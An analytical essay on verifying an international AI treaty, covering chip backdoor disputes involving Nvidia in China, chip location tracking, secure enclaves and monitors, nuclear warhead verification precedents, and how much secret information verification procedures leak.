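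Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", and it opposed adding any. In a statement that Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes, the company argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

Nvidia had no good way to prove its denial. Much of the H20's design and firmware is secret, and even publishing all of it would not have shown that the chips on sale matched the design. The company had to prove that something did not exist, much like a state accused of hiding a data centre.

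The summons was not a formal penalty, and Geopolitechs estimates that the likely fines were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The greater threat was a full cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products.

The regulator may also have had commercial motives. Geopolitechs notes that scepticism about the H20 had risen in China after two US cabinet members publicly called the chip outdated and said that selling it could curb Huawei's growth there. A government that wanted to help Huawei had a reason to cast doubt on Nvidia. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much Chinese officials feared a backdoor, but better evidence of how easily a state can reject foreign equipment that nobody can prove is safe.

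Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China after the block ended, but its H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million. The United States then relaxed its policy further. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. A rule in January 2026 allowed officials to consider licences case by case.

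By autumn 2026, Nvidia was again selling large numbers of chips in China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter for licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. But on 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. The company did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

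Suspicion of backdoors did not stop Chinese customers from buying billions of dollars' worth of American chips. But a treaty would require more trust than these purchases did, because a verifier has to rely on the data the chip signs, while a company can still use a chip it distrusts by keeping it on an isolated network.

### Chip tracking since the summons

Nvidia meanwhile developed its own tracking software. *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, which Wccftech published in December 2025, reports that the software had no kill switch. Its official purpose was to help large cloud companies manage their chips.

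On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out its chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not a declared data centre from an undeclared one nearby.

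The same announcement described a new national security team at Nvidia, staffed by people with government experience, that would work with the US intelligence community. Even if the team only looks for smugglers, that is unlikely to reassure anyone in Beijing who already suspected Nvidia of helping American intelligence.

The Chip Security Act also advanced. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The draft allowed inspections or company declarations instead of signals from the chips.

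The bill would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills restricting exports to China. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package.

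A treaty could use similar location checks, with both sides deciding who receives the reports. But Chinese officials first encountered the technology as a way for the United States to enforce its export controls, so it will probably be harder to present later as neutral equipment.

### Huawei's own enclaves

China could avoid American enclaves by using its own. In 2024 researchers at Huawei published Ascend-CC, an enclave design for the company's Ascend AI chips. Ascend-CC is designed to protect the model and data even if the rest of the server is untrustworthy, whereas Nvidia's version needs a second enclave on the server's main processor. The researchers tested Ascend-CC with the public models Llama 2 and Llama 3 and reported little slowdown.

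A Huawei enclave would make China less afraid of theft and remote shutdown. But Huawei would hold the root key, so the United States would have to worry that Huawei might sign false results for the Chinese government.

Britain spent years trying to establish whether it could trust Huawei's telephone network equipment. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined the company's source code. Huawei funded the centre, and a board led by British intelligence officials later oversaw it. In 2018 the board said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the reviewers, despite years of access to the source code and cooperation from Huawei, could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. In 2020, after American sanctions disrupted the company's supply of chips, the government ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

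### Open designs

One remedy is open security designs, which Baker and colleagues call for. If experts from both countries could examine the security parts of a chip, it would be much harder to include secret firmware or hidden functions.

Companies have already brought a small open security chip to market. Google and several partners announced the OpenTitan project in 2019, and its first chip became commercially available in early 2024. The chip is a root of trust, a component that stores keys and checks a machine's software as it starts. It took more than four years to produce, even though it is far simpler than an AI chip.

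Reviewing a design costs much less than developing a new AI chip, but the makers of leading chips would have to decide how much of the chip to disclose beyond the security circuit. If they disclosed only the circuit, a hidden connection elsewhere in the chip could bypass it. Nvidia would probably object to publishing its whole design for the same reason AI companies object to publishing their models.

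Even if the design is completely open and the parties agree on every line of it, the factory could still add something to the chips they receive.

### Comparing finished chips with the design

A laboratory can check the factory's work, but this destroys the chip it examines. The laboratory removes one layer at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and compares the images with the approved layout.

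In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany tested this method on four chips from different generations of manufacturing. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, so that the real chips no longer matched them, and another team looked for the differences. It found 37, and the three it missed were all on the most modern chip, which used a 28-nanometre process.

AI chips are much harder to check. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, made with a process several generations newer. At one pixel for every 5 nanometres, an image of a single layer would contain about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 50 million pixels a second would need about a week per layer, so scanning all of the chip's more than a dozen layers would take several months. The smallest structures might require finer images.

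The laboratory would also need to interpret its photographs. Engineers write a chip's design as code, which software converts into a layout of transistors and wires. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to check that a scanned layout matches the original code. Some alterations are also hard to see. Becker's method left the visible layout unchanged, although other researchers later showed that electron microscopes could detect this kind of alteration.

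Checking a small security chip made with an older process is therefore realistic, probably within months once the laboratory is ready. Reliably checking a leading AI chip remains a research problem, and the maker would have to share its confidential layout with the inspectors.

### Randomly chosen samples

Scanning destroys a chip, so inspectors can't scan the chips they will use. Instead, they can choose chips at random, scan most of them and install the rest. The manufacturer can't prepare clean chips for inspection and altered ones for use, because it doesn't know which chips will be scanned.

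Suppose inspectors take 101 chips from a large delivery, scan 100 and install the last one. If the manufacturer altered a share f of the chips, the chance that the installed chip is altered and all the scanned ones are clean is f × (1 − f)^100. The manufacturer maximizes this chance by altering about 1% of the chips. It would then succeed about once in 270 attempts, and the inspectors would catch it 63% of the time, assuming a scan always detects an alteration.

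Inspectors face worse odds if they need many chips and a single altered one can defeat the system. If a site needs 1,000 network taps and the manufacturer alters 0.1% of them, the site will probably receive at least one altered tap. A scan of 100 other taps would find no altered ones about 90% of the time. The parties can reduce this risk by having several devices check each other.

At an assumed price of $30,000 per AI chip, destroying 100 would cost $3 million, not counting the scans. For simple devices, the scans would probably cost more than the devices. Sampling takes little time once a scanning method exists, but it can't reveal a weakness in the approved design, which every chip would share. Guards also have to watch the selected chips until they are installed, in case someone swaps them.

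### A trusted monitor around an untrusted chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, would remove the need to trust the AI chip itself. A separate processor, whose design both sides can inspect, would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would monitor the data going in and out, check it against agreed rules and sign the result. If the AI chip had a backdoor, any signal to or from it would have to go through this processor.

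This makes the problem smaller, since both sides need to trust a monitor with open code and a simpler design rather than a whole AI chip. The monitor still can't be very simple, because an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes of data a second with neighbouring chips. Baker and colleagues count FlexHEG as a network tap, and think that some versions could be added to existing chips but that the strongest would require new hardware around the chips.

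"Flexible" means that the parties could update the rules. The monitor could also enforce them, for example by refusing to run a training job above an agreed size. A prover would see this as an official version of the remote shutdown it fears. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In a treaty between two states, an update could require signatures from both, so that neither could disable the other's chips alone. But the verifier then could not use the monitor to stop a violation without the violator's consent.

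Another weakness is the enclosure, which has to resist tampering inside the prover's own building. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee that a highly capable state has not tampered with unguarded hardware. FlexHEG would therefore probably still need guards or cameras. The monitor might cost little compared with an AI chip, but developing it and fitting it to millions of chips would be expensive.

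### How long custom silicon would take

One estimate is that custom silicon for verification would take six to ten years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagree widely about this.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what engineers would have to build. OpenTitan took four years, which is a reasonable guide for a small security chip made with an established process, though urgent government funding under a treaty might shorten that. Building new security features into a leading AI chip would take longer, because the makers would first have to agree on a design, then include it in a future generation of chips, test it against attackers and produce it in large numbers. If a treaty also had to wait until most older chips had been replaced, six to ten years would not be surprising. That estimate is much less convincing for network taps, which can use parts already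 on sale.

### Taking the signing keys away from the vendor

The false attestation described above works because one company holds the root key. The two states could end the company's sole control over certificates by requiring that both states sign each one.

At a guarded site, inspectors from both countries would watch each chip create its key pair. Each country would then sign the chip's public key with its own root key, and the verifier would reject any attestation from a chip without both signatures. The chip's maker could still certify a key on an ordinary computer, but the verifier would no longer accept the maker's certificate. The countries could apply the same rule to firmware, so a chip would load an update only if both had signed it.

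The procedure would be cheap and could be ready within months. The organisation that manages the internet's address system has held similar ceremonies since 2010, in which volunteers from different countries must be present before anyone can use its most important key. The chip is more difficult, because current processors check firmware against a key that the maker chose during production. The maker would have to change the chip or agree to give up control, which could add years.

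Joint signatures also don't protect against faults in the hardware. If the chip's maker kept a copy of the secret numbers it burned into the chip, or weakened the random number generator, it could still work out the chip's private key after both states had certified it. Because each state could block an update, a political dispute might also leave a known security flaw unrepaired.

### Simple devices that each side builds for itself

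Cankaya's design, which uses network taps and a sealed room, does not need a chip that both sides trust. Under this design, a state trusts no digital device that it did not manufacture and assemble at home, even after an inspection. Each state therefore builds the devices it relies on, and the system limits the harm those devices could do to the other side.

For example, the verifier trusts the hashes from a tap it built. The prover doesn't have to trust the tap, because it receives a copy of everything the tap sends and can check the hashes by recomputing them. The tap could still leak information through the timing of its hashes, so another device would pass them on in a way that removes such signals.

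Likewise, the sealed room releases a verdict only if all its computers agree, so a single compromised machine can block a verdict but can't forge one.

The taps would be deliberately simple, with no software to alter. Cankaya suggests making each one out of several small devices from different suppliers and comparing their results. Neither country would need the most advanced factories, since both can already make simple chips with older processes. The computers that repeat the work are more complicated and harder to secure, so the design uses several and keeps them isolated.

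Cankaya also argues that such a system doesn't have to be perfect, because a state that wants to appear compliant can't risk being caught. Cheating is a bad choice if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is five times the expected gain, a detection rate above 20% is enough. However, a state could build a copy of the whole system and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably. The calculation also only works if detection has consequences, and a state could blame a failed check on a fault in the other side's device.

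This approach would be the quickest of the hardware remedies to deploy if it met MIRI's target of cheap installation within months, but nobody has yet built the full system. It would also rely heavily on guards to watch the cables and on inspectors to check random samples of the equipment and make sure that nobody replaced it. The prover would have to let foreign devices into its most sensitive data centres, a problem that American and Russian weapons laboratories also faced when they tried to design warhead detectors that both countries could trust.

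## The nuclear precedent: confirming a warhead without seeing its design

American and Russian treaties have limited deployed nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check those limits by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this does not work for warheads in storage or on their way to being dismantled. The inspector sees a sealed container and has to decide whether it holds a real warhead. If the inspector can't tell, a state could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon.

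Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, so a detector can find it through the container. But the same radiation can reveal how much plutonium a warhead holds, its exact composition and how the parts fit together. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considered every measurement method they could identify. They concluded that each one could expose weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, according to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear states from helping other countries build nuclear weapons, so neither government could legally have shown such data to international inspectors.

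### Information barriers

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no. The detectors and the computer sit inside a shielded enclosure, and a light on the outside turns green or red. If anyone opens the enclosure during a measurement, the system shuts down.

The computer can assess the object in two ways. The attribute method checks it against agreed thresholds. One Russian-built device checked whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and whether there was less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, a ratio typical of weapons material. The thresholds are not secret, so both sides can discuss them freely. But a plain lump of suitable plutonium would pass all three tests. Glaser and colleagues add that a host who knows the thresholds also knows which deceptions will work. If a warhead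 contained 4 kilograms, the host could remove almost half and still pass all three.

With the template method, the computer compares the object's detailed radiation pattern with that of a reference warhead. This method is harder to fool and can distinguish one type of warhead from another. However, the stored pattern is secret, and the inspector needs a good reason to believe that the reference warhead is real.

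### Authentication and certification

Both methods require two kinds of trust. The host has to be sure that the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement. Arms control specialists call the first check certification and the second authentication. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes either task as relatively straightforward alone. Doing both is harder because a barrier that keeps secrets from the inspector also hides the evidence the inspector would use to check the barrier. Each side also wants to be the last to examine the device in private, in case the other has tampered with it.

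MacArthur and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The two sides design the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host examines and certifies several copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the visit and at least one more to take home and examine in any way it likes.
4. The two sides test the chosen copy together and then use it.

The host gets the last private look but, as with the random sampling of AI chips, can't know which copy the inspector will pick.

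The joint test is the least developed step. A good test would use a plutonium sample that the host could not recognise, since a rigged device could otherwise give correct readings only during the test. But the sample would contain kilograms of plutonium and the test would take place in the host's own building, so MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how to keep the host from knowing which sample was in use. They knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host would allow. They also assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed, so they don't address the most difficult case, in which at least one does not.

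### The Trilateral Initiative

The longest attempt to put an information barrier into service was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. It aimed to place plutonium and uranium from weapons under permanent IAEA inspection while their shape and composition were still secret. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties decided against confirming that an object was a warhead or part of one, because that would have raised much greater security concerns and required trusted templates. They settled for checking that a container held weapons-grade plutonium above a minimum mass.

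Under the plan, each device would be built in the country that used it, and the IAEA would have to confirm that its results could be trusted. In 2001 Shea called this the agency's most challenging task. *AVNG* (Smith and Macarthur 2019) records that all three parties took part in the initial design of the plutonium device, the United States paid for it, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons institute in Sarov, built it. The complete system was ready in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

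*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke et al., 2010) describes a three-day trial that June. A 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-grade plutonium turned all three lights green. The device also gave the correct pattern for smaller samples, for plutonium of the wrong composition, and for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When the operators opened a door or cut the power, the device shut down as designed. All the samples were unclassified, although the operators disguised one container so that the device would treat it as secret. In 2000, by contrast, American scientists had used a different barrier to measure a real weapon component in front of a Russian delegation.

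The American observers in Sarov sat in a conference room outside the secure area and each afternoon watched a video of that morning's measurements. To make sure it was not an old recording, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. The baggage tag had the same purpose as the random number a verifier sends to an enclave, but it could not show whether the electronics were rigged.

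The initiative's working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That verdict was generous, because the device was unfinished and its authentication was unresolved. Shea, who had run the office and had reason to think well of its work, blames the end of the project mainly on politics. A separate American–Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium had drawn attention away, and the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. They declared the initiative a success and closed it. Even if the device had been finished, both governments would have had to be willing to use it.

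### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to study how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of warheads. The exercises used mock warheads, but Britain was still legally barred from telling the Norwegians anything about weapon design. In the first exercises, held in Norway, the countries swapped roles, with Norway acting as the nuclear power and Britain as the inspector. The UK government (2010) reports that these included the first field test of two jointly designed information barriers, in June 2009.

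In December 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment to plan how they would inspect it. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts would not provide building plans or discuss how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors could not work out where someone might remove material or judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work. They also could not rule out that the hosts could use something in the building to fool the detector. Fire and explosives rules reduced their time inside and made it harder for them to talk to each other. They left without a clear idea of how the operations they had discussed fitted into dismantling a warhead.

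No information barrier could have fixed this, because the hosts were protecting the building and the container as well as the warhead. In AI verification, an inspector checking network taps inside a military data centre would probably face the same difficulty.

The project's own barrier was a cheap, battery-powered device made from standard electronic parts. It checked one attribute, the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. The team tested it on samples of several hundred grams in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014. By 2015, after eight years of work, the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom were still considering how to interpret its results for an unknown object in the field.

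### A zero-knowledge test for objects

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a zero-knowledge protocol in *Nature* designed to avoid recording the secret at all, which would remove the need for a barrier. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains it with a puzzle. Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him what it is. Suppose each holds 30. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets, and Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He already knew that an honest Alice would produce 100, so he learns nothing about the 30.

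If the cups held 30 and 20, Alice could prepare buckets of 70 and 80 and hope that Bob paired them so that both totals came to 100. Half the time he would pair them the other way and count 110 and 90. Her chance of going undetected five times in a row is 1 in 32.

In the real protocol, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and reaches an array of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, which can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The tubes contain no electronics to tamper with. Before the inspection, the host exposes each tube to just enough neutrons that those passing through a genuine warhead would bring it to an agreed total. This preload is effectively a negative image of the warhead, so the inspector must not see it. The inspector chooses which set of tubes to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under test.

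The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything about the warhead either. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and the warhead produces 400 bubbles in a particular tube, so the host needs a preload of 600. Such counts typically vary by about the square root of their average. If the preload were exactly 600 every time, only the other 400 would vary, and the totals would scatter by about 20. An inspector who saw enough totals could work out the 400. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) therefore requires a preload that also varies randomly around 600. The totals then scatter by about 32, the same as for 1,000 bubbles with no object in the beam.

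The 2014 results came from computer simulations of a test ball about 19 centimetres across, made of tungsten and other non-nuclear materials. The simulated inspections could detect when tungsten had been removed or replaced with lead. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) shows a case with 543 grams, or 7% of the tungsten, missing.

### The laboratory test

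Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method with real neutrons. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven detectors behind it. They added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector, and compared five objects with the reference:

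| Object under the hood | Chance that a genuine object would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The genuine object gave a flat result with about the expected scatter, and three of the four fakes were obvious. The fourth, an aluminium substitution, was borderline. An inspector using a 5% limit would have caught it but would also reject one genuine object in twenty. With a 1% limit, the fake would have passed. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

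They also calculated the odds that a host who cheats on a larger scale would escape detection. Suppose only one of ten objects, the reference, is genuine, and the host prepares one correct preload and nine that match the fakes. The inspector has a 10% chance of pairing the correct preload with the reference, in which case everything matches. If noise hides the mismatch in a tenth of the other cases, that adds 9%. The host would escape detection 19% of the time in one round, but less than 1% of the time in three independent rounds.

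The experiment showed the basic idea works on metal cubes at one angle and one neutron energy. It did not use nuclear material, and nobody tried to defeat it. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a different physical method that also protects the secret without electronics or software.

### The reference warhead and failed tests

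A panel at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, examined the 2014 protocol and found that it left a large part of the problem unsolved. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) points out that the protocol shows only that objects are alike, so a set of empty containers would also match perfectly. The inspector needs at least one warhead that it already trusts, which the protocol cannot supply. Glaser and his co-authors would take this reference warhead from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. The panel replied that a state might put a fake on a deployed missile to deceive the inspector, and suggested comparing warheads from several missiles that the inspector picks.

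The panel also worried about failed tests, because only a perfect match gives a flat result. If the neutron source failed at the start, the tubes would show the bare preload, and with it the design. Even a slight misalignment could leave faint traces that added up over many inspections, even if the warhead passed each one. The same problem makes the equipment difficult to test, because showing that it can reject a fake requires running a fake through it, which could reveal part of the preload.

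The panel suggested, among other remedies, mixing up the tubes before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the counts no longer form an image. Glaser and Goldston suggested a physical version of a cryptographic commitment: photographing the tubes without developing the film. The host could then check the tubes in private for leaked information before releasing them, and the film would later show whether the host had altered anything.

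### No treaty has used these tools

No arms control treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test to confirm a warhead. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed inspectors to use neutron detectors, but only to check that objects the host had declared non-nuclear really were. That check needs no information barrier, because if the declaration is true, the object contains no warhead design to protect. New START expired in February 2026, and *A New Strategic Reality* (Zubenko, 2026) reported in March that the two countries had no new agreement.

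The main reason is probably that no treaty has needed such equipment. Governments could verify limits on deployed weapons by counting missiles and bombers, and they never agreed to limits on stored warheads, which would have required more than counting. The timing was also bad, because interest was highest in the late 1990s, before the devices were ready. By the time the Russian device worked, there was no agreement to use it in.

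In 2011, experts from Britain, Norway, the United States and 12 countries without nuclear weapons agreed that the technology needed major development before all parties could have confidence in it. Later work has made some progress on record-keeping. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track declared warheads without revealing sensitive details. It combines hash functions, including one from a Russian standard, in a way meant to satisfy both sides. However, even a perfect record of a container's movements does not establish what is inside it.

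### How far the comparison with AI goes

Secret AI models raise the same dilemma of authentication and certification, and many proposed remedies are the same, including joint design, random selection and a device that reports only a verdict. The reference problem also carries over, because the published hash that an enclave checks may belong to a weak model while the developer keeps a stronger one elsewhere.

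AI is in some ways easier to verify than a warhead. Two copies of a file are either identical or not, so inspectors don't have to allow for neutron noise or misalignment, and a failed hash comparison does not reveal the weights. Researchers can also practise on public models and ordinary chips, whereas the British and Norwegian team needed a licensed nuclear site to test its device on plutonium. That requirement limits how many people can look for flaws.

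The comparison with AI models fails after the check, because models can be copied. Once inspectors have confirmed a warhead, they can seal it, track it and watch its destruction, which leaves the state with one fewer. Deleting a model achieves nothing if a copy remains. The Trilateral Initiative's working group assumed that a state would have to divert about 1% of the monitored stockpile to change the strategic balance, and chose its sample sizes accordingly. AI verification has no such margin, because a single hidden copy has all of the model's capabilities.

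Models also change much faster than warheads. A warhead design can stay in service for decades, so inspectors could use one trusted reference for most of a treaty's life. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and each update changes the hash, even if the model behaves almost as before. A list of banned hashes would also miss a forbidden model if someone changed a single weight.

Inspectors can count chips, even though they can't count models the way they count warheads. Nuclear treaties similarly counted missiles instead of looking inside warheads. But a missile can carry only so many warheads and has few other uses, while a chip used to answer customers' questions can later help train a secret model.

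A leak could also do more damage with AI than with warheads. Stolen weights would give a rival the whole model, whereas a stolen warhead design would add little to what the United States or Russia could already build, since each has thousands of warheads.

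## What leaks even if the proof is perfect

Even if the proofs are sound, nobody has tampered with the equipment, and the sealed room releases only what both sides agreed to, the rival still learns the answers to its questions and can observe much of the checking. The fifth condition is that none of this gives away anything valuable.

A zero-knowledge proof still reveals the result being proved and, as Cankaya notes, whatever that result implies about the secret. If a state proves that its best model fails a test, its rival learns this, even if the state had been hinting that it had a much stronger model.

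### What a yes or no can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if the verifier could have guessed it. If the verifier is 99% sure that a model will pass, a pass carries about a hundredth of a bit, while a fail carries more than six bits.

A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 16 trillion bits. If a verifier received a thousand verdicts a day, and each revealed one full bit of the weights, copying the model would take about 44 million years. Verdicts alone are therefore useless for stealing a model. Full answers from the model are riskier, because a rival that collects enough of them can train its own model to imitate the original.

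A test score contains far less information than the weights, so it is much easier to extract. In the earlier example of a weapons test, the model answered 173 of 1,000 questions correctly and the verifier saw only "pass". If the verifier could choose a new threshold after each answer, it would need just ten answers to find the exact score:

| Is the score below... | Answer | Scores still possible |
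|---|---|---|
| 512? | Yes | 0 to 511 |
| 256? | Yes | 0 to 255 |
| 128? | No | 128 to 255 |
| 192? | Yes | 128 to 191 |
| 160? | No | 160 to 191 |
| 176? | Yes | 160 to 175 |
| 168? | No | 168 to 175 |
| 172? | No | 172 to 175 |
| 174? | Yes | 172 to 173 |
| 173? | No | 173 |

The last few answers mostly reflect luck, because the model's score on another 1,000 questions of equal difficulty would typically differ from its average by about 12. After six answers, the rival would therefore know most of what it could learn from the test.

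The simplest remedy is to write one threshold into the treaty and test each model against it once, so the verifier gets at most one bit per model. But a series of verdicts can still reveal a state's progress. If a developer submits a new version every month and the passes stop in June, the rival knows when the developer's state reached the threshold. Any later change to the threshold should apply only to new models, since retesting an old model could give the verifier a second bit about it.

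Harack and colleagues want provers to be able to choose when and where they demonstrate what their computers did. A state could then avoid answering at an awkward moment, such as during a crisis. But a rival may draw conclusions from a delay, so a fixed schedule for all models would probably give away less.

### Limiting the questions

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes an AI auditor that could answer a wider range of questions. A language model inside an enclave reads the prover's private files and answers the verifier's questions with true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tested it on the software behind 21 computer science papers. One question was whether the code implemented the system that the paper described, a kind of question that no existing zero-knowledge proof could easily settle.

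A spying verifier could use the same flexibility to extract a secret key by asking whether the first bit is 1, then asking about the second, and so on. Rowstron therefore limits a session to about 40 questions. Each answer is one of four options and so reveals at most two bits, which means a session can leak at most about 80 bits.

That is too little to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could carry 320 bits, so a treaty would need to limit the total over its whole duration. Keys deserve special care because a rival that had already stolen an encrypted copy of a model would need only the key to read it. Harack and colleagues describe one option in which couriers would deliver encrypted data and its keys separately to an isolated data centre. Cankaya's design keeps even encrypted data inside the prover's own building, which leaves fewer chances to intercept it.

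Limiting the number of bits does less to protect training methods, because a short answer about a method can be very valuable. Suppose a developer has found that one of a thousand possible changes to its training greatly improves its models. Ten yes-or-no answers could identify the change and save a rival months of experiments. The parties therefore need to agree on what the verifier may ask as well as how often.

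Baker and colleagues point out that a prover who knows the tests can check the content of what leaves the building as well as the amount. But the prover could also use that knowledge to cheat. They suggest that if the tests have to stay secret, the approved program could let a test run the model but not read individual weights.

Secret questions still give the verifier some room to spy. If it filled a biology test with questions about one unusual laboratory technique, the verdict would show whether the prover's model could answer them. The two sides could prevent this by fixing the share of questions on each subject and having experts from a third country draw the questions at random from a large pool.

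Human auditors can follow up on unexpected findings, but they need to see intermediate results and will remember them. Baker and colleagues note that an AI auditor could do similar work and then have its memory wiped, but they are unsure when AI systems will be reliable enough. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes automated reviews that would involve people only when necessary, which would greatly reduce how much the staff see. However, code that an automated reviewer can't interpret may be unusual because it contains a new idea, so the staff could still see some of the most valuable parts.

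The auditor in Rowstron's prototype can send material to an outside company's model for better reasoning, so the prover has to trust that company with some of its data. Running a model inside the enclave avoids this, but the paper's local option uses smaller, weaker models.

### What the procedure makes public

Even the training proofs of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which keep the architecture private, reveal the number of layers and the approximate scale. The team replies that regulators already require developers to disclose both. That is a fair answer for a commercial model, but a defence ministry training a model in secret would not have disclosed either.

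Their design also publishes a commitment at every training step and, when there is a compute limit, a running total of FLOP. Suppose a new commitment appears every minute and the total rises by 3.8 × 10^20 each time. A rival can work out that the cluster performs about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP a second, which would take roughly 16,000 H100s. The rival can also see when training starts, pauses and ends, and a run that stops far below its declared limit suggests something went wrong.

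The prover could reveal less by committing to the running total and proving only that it was under the limit. It could also publish one Merkle root a day for all of that day's steps. The verifier would no longer see the pace of training, but the prover would have up to a day to alter its records before they became final.

Network taps create a similar problem. The number of hashes in Cankaya's design shows how much traffic there was, though the hashes don't reveal what kind of data the tap recorded. If the prover also publishes labels so that the verifier can choose particular jobs to check, a rival can see how much of the traffic is answers to customers. Sending hashes at a constant rate, with meaningless data filling the quiet periods, would hide the volume but not the labels.

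Verification also requires the prover to keep data it might otherwise delete. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would store the weights from the latest 100 training steps, or 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights. Cankaya wants old traffic records kept so that better software can check them later. These archives make a theft more damaging, and the verifier learns more from each new check of old data. An agreed deletion date would limit both problems, but it would also limit how far back the verifier could look for violations.

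### Power readings, delays and deliberate faults

Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI inspector used readings of chips' power, temperature, memory and activity to tell training from inference and to classify a model's size. Measurements meant to detect undeclared work can also reveal details of declared work. Even a simple power meter can reveal the size of a facility. If eighty H100s draw about 100 kilowatts, as estimated earlier, a sudden rise of 12.5 megawatts would suggest that 10,000 of them had started work.

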